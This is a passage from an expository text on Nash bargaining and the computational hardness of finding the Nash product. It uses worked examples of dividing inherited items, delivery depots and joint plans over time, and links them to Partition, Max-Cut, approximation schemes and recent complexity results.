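The result looks less strange if both people can refuse. Suppose Ruth and Omar will lose an item unless they agree on who gets it. Neither has a reason to sign an agreement that gives it to the other, but each would accept even a small chance of getting it over nothing. Neither violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because each likes a coin toss less than getting the item and more than losing it. The pair seems to prefer the toss to both results only if it is treated as one person. Peitler's argument therefore applies to an arbitrator who can impose a decision, but it does not show that two bargainers who toss a coin are irrational.

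Peitler runs into this problem when he tries to derive the scaled sum from strategic play. When two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, every division of the whole dollar has the same scaled sum, including those that give everything to one person. Suppose a game had one equilibrium in which Ruth gets everything and another in which Omar does. If each plays the strategy from their own favourite equilibrium, both get nothing. This is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Peitler uses this to prove that no game can have exactly the scaled-sum outcomes as its equilibria. His game instead leads only to the scaled-sum outcomes that give everyone a positive gain, and it requires that at least one such outcome exist.

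A party who wanted a lottery may still reject its result after losing. Conley and Wilkie imagine two free people who toss a coin to decide which will be the other's slave. Both may prefer the gamble beforehand, and it gives them equal expected gains, but the loser ends up worse off than without any agreement and will back out unless a binding contract prevents it. In the holiday example, the loser still prefers the trip to staying at home, but may ask for another toss. The winner will refuse, because the result is efficient and any change that helped the loser would make the winner worse off.

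An arbitrator who values equal chances may also feel pressure to toss again, because after the toss there is still one item and two people who want it. The best answer is that the situation has changed because the loser has already had a fair chance. That answer holds only if the earlier chance still counts after the toss. If the parties expect it not to count, and no contract binds them, they cannot treat the lottery as a feasible agreement.

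## Where finding the maximum becomes hard

With lotteries, Bill and Jack could find the Nash point by sorting nine goods and splitting at most one of them. If they rule out lotteries and cannot split a good, they have to choose one of the 512 distributions. The sorting method still works in their barter because the Nash point happens to be a distribution of whole goods. In other cases it fails, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all of those cases.

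### An even split of five items

Suppose Ruth and Omar inherit five items, which both of them value at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. A bundle is worth the sum of its items, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If Ruth's bundle is worth x, Omar's is worth 30 − x, so the Nash product is

x(30 − x) = 225 − (x − 15)².

The Nash product reaches 225 only if each person gets items worth exactly 15. They can do this by giving one person the items worth 8 and 7 and the other person the rest.

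A natural shortcut is to hand out the items from the most valuable down, each to whoever has less so far. Ruth takes the 8, Omar takes the 7 and the 6, and Ruth takes the 5, which leaves them with 13 each. Either can then take the 4. If Ruth does, the product is 17 × 13 = 221, and moving a single item cannot raise it. A move from the larger bundle to the smaller one raises the product only if the item is worth less than the gap between the bundles. The gap here is 4, and Ruth's least valuable item is worth 4. To reach the maximum of 15 × 15 = 225, Ruth would have to exchange her 8 for Omar's 6.

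Trial and error soon finds the even split of five items, but with a long list the parties face a problem called Partition, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be separated into two groups with equal sums. If both parties value the items at the numbers in any such list, with total 2T, and one party receives items worth x, the Nash product is T² − (x − T)². Its maximum is therefore T² exactly when an even split exists, so a fast method for maximizing the Nash product would also solve Partition.

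Partition belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions we can check in polynomial time. We can check a proposed split by adding up the two bundles, but finding an equal one may be much harder. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Partition is NP-hard, and *Tractable Fragments of the Maximum Nash Welfare Problem* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2021) points out that maximizing the Nash product for two parties with identical additive values is too. Polynomial-time methods exist for such problems only if P equals NP. That question is still open, but most researchers expect that the two are not equal.

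Exchange rates don't help here, because at equal weights all 32 distributions have the same total, and at any other weights the best distribution gives everything to one person. Lotteries would remove the difficulty. Once Ruth and Omar have 13 each, they can toss a coin for the last item, so that each has an expected value of 15.

### Why this hardness is mild

The number of distributions doubles with every item, but the number of different totals often grows much more slowly. We can therefore keep a table of the totals Ruth can reach. With the first item, these are 0 and 8; with the first two, 0, 7, 8 and 15. The target of 15 has already appeared, so the search can stop.

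If the two parties value the goods differently, the table needs a second entry. For each total u that Ruth can reach with the goods considered so far, let F(u) be the most that Omar can have at the same time. If the next good is worth a to Ruth and b to Omar, one of them must take it, so

new F(u) = the larger of F(u − a) and F(u) + b.

After the last good, we multiply each u by its F(u) and pick the largest product. With 100 goods, each worth a whole number up to 100 to Ruth, the table has at most 10,001 columns, and filling it takes about a million steps. Checking every distribution separately would mean computing about 10³⁰ products.

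The table becomes unmanageable when the values have many digits. If Ruth's values have 28 digits each, she may have up to 10³⁰ different totals. So the table does not contradict NP-hardness, which concerns how running time grows with the length of the input, including the digits of the values. But utilities come from questions about lotteries, and few people could answer these precisely enough to fix a third digit, so the table is enough for a couple dividing their belongings.

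Even with 28-digit values, rounding quickly gives a nearly optimal answer. After considering each good, we group Ruth's totals into bands, with the top of each band 0.01 per cent above its bottom, and keep only the entry in each band that is best for Omar. Each time, this lowers Ruth's total by at most 0.01 per cent and never lowers Omar's. After 100 goods, the best remaining product is within 1 per cent of the true maximum, and the table never has more than 700,000 entries.

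For m goods and an error of ε, we use bands with a relative width of ε/m, and the number of bands grows in proportion to m/ε and to the number of digits. Computer scientists call this method a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, because its running time is polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/ε. Garg and colleagues show that such a scheme exists for any fixed number of parties with additive values, even if their bargaining weights differ.

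The error a fast method is allowed has to scale with the values of the items. Inoue and Kobayashi (2022), in *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization*, note that no fast method can always come within a fixed number of units of the best geometric mean of the utilities (for two parties, the square root of the product) unless P equals NP. If one could, multiplying all the values by a large enough number would make every distribution short of the best miss it by more than the permitted error, so the method would have to find the exact maximum. For parties with identical values, they instead limit the error to any chosen fraction of the value of the most valuable item. In this case, the shortcut of handing out the largest items first always comes within a factor of 1.061 of the best geometric mean, and in the example with five items it falls short by 0.9 per cent.

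The exact maximum is easy to find for some lists of goods. If 60 goods come in three kinds, with 20 of each, there are only 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 different divisions. The problem can also be easier when goods have very unequal values. *Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) studies parties for whom each good is worth more than all the lower-ranked goods together. If two such parties have identical values, one takes the top good and the other takes everything else. If their values differ, an exact polynomial-time method exists when they rank the goods in the same order, or when each good is worth at least twice the next one to each party. Nobody has yet found such a method for the general case with a fixed number of parties.

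Even for such goods, assigning them one at a time can miss the maximum. Suppose four goods are worth 11, 5, 2 and 1 to Ruth and 125, 100, 17 and 5 to Omar. Ruth should get the first and Omar the second. If we then assign the third good and after it the fourth, each to whoever raises the product more, Ruth gets both and the product is 14 × 100 = 1,400. Giving Omar the third good and Ruth the fourth yields 12 × 117 = 1,404.

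### When the disagreement point is not zero

The rounding method keeps the error in each party's utility within 1 per cent, but Nash's rule multiplies gains. If Omar gets 101 from an agreement and 100 without one, losing 1 per cent of his utility wipes out his gain. If a party has utility u and gain g, losing a fraction ε of the utility reduces the gain by a fraction εu/g. In the original barter, Jack has a utility of 11 and a gain of 5, so losing 1 per cent of his utility reduces his gain by 2.2 per cent. Narrower bands can make up for this, and the method stays fast unless the gain is a tiny fraction of the utility.

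When gains can be that small, no fast method can guarantee anything unless P equals NP. Suppose Ruth owns the five items and Omar owns a piano that is worth 16 to Ruth and 14 to Omar. If Ruth trades items worth y for the piano, she gains 16 − y and Omar gains y − 14. Since y is a whole number, both gain only if it is 15. Ruth can offer exactly 15, but only because some of the items add up to that amount, which is half of their total.

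We can build the same trade from any list of numbers with a total of 2T by making the piano worth T + 1 to Ruth and T − 1 to Omar. A trade that benefits both exists exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. A method that guaranteed even a millionth of the largest Nash product would have to find this trade whenever it existed, so it would solve Partition. It is therefore NP-hard even to tell whether any trade would benefit both people. Allowing a lottery again removes the difficulty, because Ruth can raffle one item to make the expected value of what she gives Omar exactly T.

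The table of totals still gives an exact answer in these cases when the numbers are small. Rounding can fail only when both parties gain very little from the bargain compared with what they already have.

### Values that depend on combinations

Additive values leave out goods that substitute for each other and goods that work better together. Suppose two delivery firms divide a set of depots connected by roads. A firm can serve a road if it owns the depot on at least one end, and it values its depots by the number of roads it can serve. If the depots are the four corners of a square, with a road along each side, each firm can serve three roads when it takes two neighbouring corners and all four when it takes two opposite corners.

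Both firms can serve a road only if its two depots go to different firms. Their utilities therefore add up to the number of roads plus the number of roads whose depots are split between the firms. Maximizing this total is equivalent to solving Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

Finding the Nash point remains hard when the firms can use lotteries. They value depots in the same way, so they can divide the depots into two groups and toss a coin for who gets which. Each firm then expects half of the total utility. The Nash point therefore gives each firm half of the largest possible total, and finding it means solving Max-Cut. The methods for convex feasible sets fail because they rely on finding the largest weighted sum of utilities, which is NP-hard here.

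Rounding can't bring the firms as close to the maximum as they like, either. Among the results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is a proof, by an OpenAI model, that no fast method can guarantee a larger share of the maximum in Max-Cut than a known method does, which is about 87.86 per cent, unless P equals NP. This also limits what the firms can achieve. Let R be the number of roads and C the largest number that can run between the two groups. C is at least R/2, because a random division separates the ends of half the roads on average. If a method guaranteed 96 per cent of the largest total, R + C, at least

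0.96(R + C) − R = 0.96C − 0.04R ≥ 0.88C

roads would run between the groups, which is more than the limit allows.

When goods work better together, a party's values may be supermodular, meaning that an extra item adds at least as much to a larger bundle as to any smaller bundle inside it. Bebchuk (2025), in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations*, proved that with such values it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. The proof uses a network in which every point has three links. Each link becomes a party, and each point becomes a set of three items, one for each of its links. Each link party needs at least one of the two items that match it. One further party values complete sets, and each complete set multiplies its value by a huge number. The best allocation therefore gives every link party an item while breaking up as few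 sets as possible. This amounts to finding the smallest group of points that touches every link, which is also NP-hard.

Bebchuk's proof needs 151 parties for a network of 100 points, so it does not cover two parties, but a different construction gives the same result for them. Suppose Ruth and Omar divide n machines, and choose a number k smaller than n. Ruth's bundle is worth 0 with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 pairs of compatible machines, 1 with exactly that many, and 1 more for each further pair. Omar's bundle is worth 0 with fewer than n − k machines, 1 with exactly that many, and 1 more for each further machine. Both sets of values are supermodular.

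For both to gain, Ruth can have at most k machines. Since k machines form only k(k − 1)/2 pairs, every machine in Ruth's bundle must be compatible with every other. Finding k such machines is the Clique problem, which is NP-hard. A method that guaranteed any fraction of the largest product would have to find them whenever they existed.

Unlike the delivery firms, Ruth and Omar can solve their problem with a lottery. A coin toss for all the machines already gives both a positive expected gain. More generally, when two parties both have supermodular values, any weighted sum of their utilities is a supermodular function of the first party's bundle. We can maximize such a function quickly if we can quickly compute any bundle's value. The Nash point with lotteries is then also easy to find.

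### What the hardness claims assume

All the hardness claims above assume only that P does not equal NP. They rule out polynomial-time methods but do not establish how slow the best method must be. For that, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 and confirmed the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the disproof is correct, lower limits on running time that rest on the hypothesis lose their support, but the NP-hardness results are unaffected.

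An exact method can also take more than polynomial time and still be much faster than checking every distribution. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes such a method for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Partition is the case in which the target is half the total. The method's running time for n numbers grows in proportion to 2^(0.49n). For 100 items, 2^(0.49n) is about 560 trillion, compared with about 10³⁰ possible distributions.

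Some results for larger groups used another assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it can be NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question of the field. An OpenAI model has since proved it. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) noted that the proof had a certificate in Lean, though people had only begun trying to understand it. Results that used the conjecture now need only the assumption that P does not equal NP.

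With many parties, the table of totals becomes impractical because each party adds a dimension. Researchers therefore look for approximate solutions and measure them by the geometric mean of the utilities. For additive values, the best guarantee stood at about 69.2 per cent of the maximum for eight years, until Viswanathan (2026) raised it by a small constant in *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm*. In an earlier paper, *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP*, Viswanathan (2026) showed that no fast method can guarantee more than about 92.9 per cent if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Aggarwal and colleagues can guarantee nearly 70.7 per cent when each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods together. In *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026) proved that finding the exact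 maximum is NP-hard even with only three kinds of goods. They also gave a scheme that reaches any desired accuracy when the number of kinds is fixed, but left open whether the exact problem is hard with two kinds.

### Joint plans over time

Two parties may also bargain over a plan for a long series of decisions, such as where a shared van should go each morning. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the process is in some state and the plan chooses an action. The state and action together determine each party's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Suppose the parties know these probabilities and can always see the current state, and that each party's utility is its expected total reward.

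There are far too many plans to compare one by one, but we can describe each plan by how often it takes each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that a plan takes action a in state s, where the state includes the number of steps so far. If rᵢ(s, a) is party i's reward, its utility is

uᵢ = Σ x(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a),

which is linear in x. The only constraints are that no x(s, a) is negative and that the plan leaves each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start and the end. These are linear too. Any x that satisfies them belongs to some plan, which chooses among the actions in each state in proportion to their x(s, a).

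The feasible set therefore has straight edges, and linear programs can find the Nash point exactly. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also writes the Nash product as a function of these frequencies. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to each party's savings relative to a benchmark, which serves as the disagreement point.

This maximizes the product of the expected totals, as Nash's rule requires, but the result can be very unequal every time the parties carry out the plan. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) give an example with two plans. The first gives a total of 1 to one party, picked at random with equal chances, and nothing to the other. The second always gives each party slightly less than 0.5. The first plan is better under Nash's rule because each party's expected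 total is 0.5. They instead calculate the geometric mean of the two totals in each possible outcome and maximize its average, which is zero for the first plan because one party always gets nothing.

Their criterion protects a party who will go through the process only once and cannot risk losing. But both parties expect slightly less than they would from the gamble, so the choice is inefficient by Nash's standard. If they will repeat the process many times, the gamble's inequality will largely even out, and they have little reason to accept less.

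The criterion of Fan and colleagues is also much harder to maximize. Suppose the five inherited items arrive one at a time, and each action gives the current item to Ruth or Omar. Under Nash's rule, they can toss one coin for all five items and expect 15 each. Under Fan and colleagues' criterion, the toss scores zero because one of them always ends up with nothing. A score of 15 requires an even split in every outcome, so finding the best plan again means solving Partition. Randomizing among plans doesn't help, because the resulting score is an average of the plans' scores and can't exceed the highest of them.

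Fan and colleagues used this construction with many parties to show that even getting arbitrarily close to the best score is NP-hard. For two parties, it shows only that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. If the rewards are small whole numbers, we can again use a table by adding each party's total so far to the state. With 100 steps and rewards from 0 to 10, each party has at most 1,001 possible totals, so there are about a million pairs of totals for each original state. If the disagreement point is not zero, the criterion needs a separate rule for losses, because two negative gains have a positive product.

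The plan has to track the totals because the best action can depend on what has already happened. Fan and colleagues mention a household that disagrees about desserts, where this week's choice should depend on who got their favourite last week. Their learning method tracks the totals, and in two simulated environments it did better than a version that used only the current state.

A plan becomes harder to find if the parties cannot share what they see. Suppose Ruth and Omar are in separate rooms. Each sees the name of a country on a map and must pick one of three colours for it. Half the time they see the same country and need to pick the same colour. Otherwise they see two neighbouring countries and need to pick different colours. Each receives 1 if they succeed and nothing if they fail. They can be sure of success only if the whole map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours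 match, and deciding whether it can is NP-hard. The difficulty does not come from dividing gains, since their interests are identical, and lotteries do not remove it.

Over many steps, each party's action may depend on everything it has seen so far. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan for two such parties is complete for the complexity class NEXP, so no polynomial-time method can solve every instance, whether or not P equals NP. The result also covers parties with identical interests, so it applies to maximizing the weighted sums that the search for a Nash point depends on.

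Limiting the parties to stable plans, which both would carry out voluntarily, can make the search easier. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) study two travellers with different destinations who can save time by meeting at certain points on a network. With 20 such points, they could cooperate at about a million different combinations of them. But in a stable plan, they cooperate during only one continuous stretch of the journey. For each point where that stretch might end, they need to consider at most one stable plan, because no other stable plan ending there is faster for both. The travellers can therefore list all the relevant plans in polynomial time and use a bargaining rule to choose among them.
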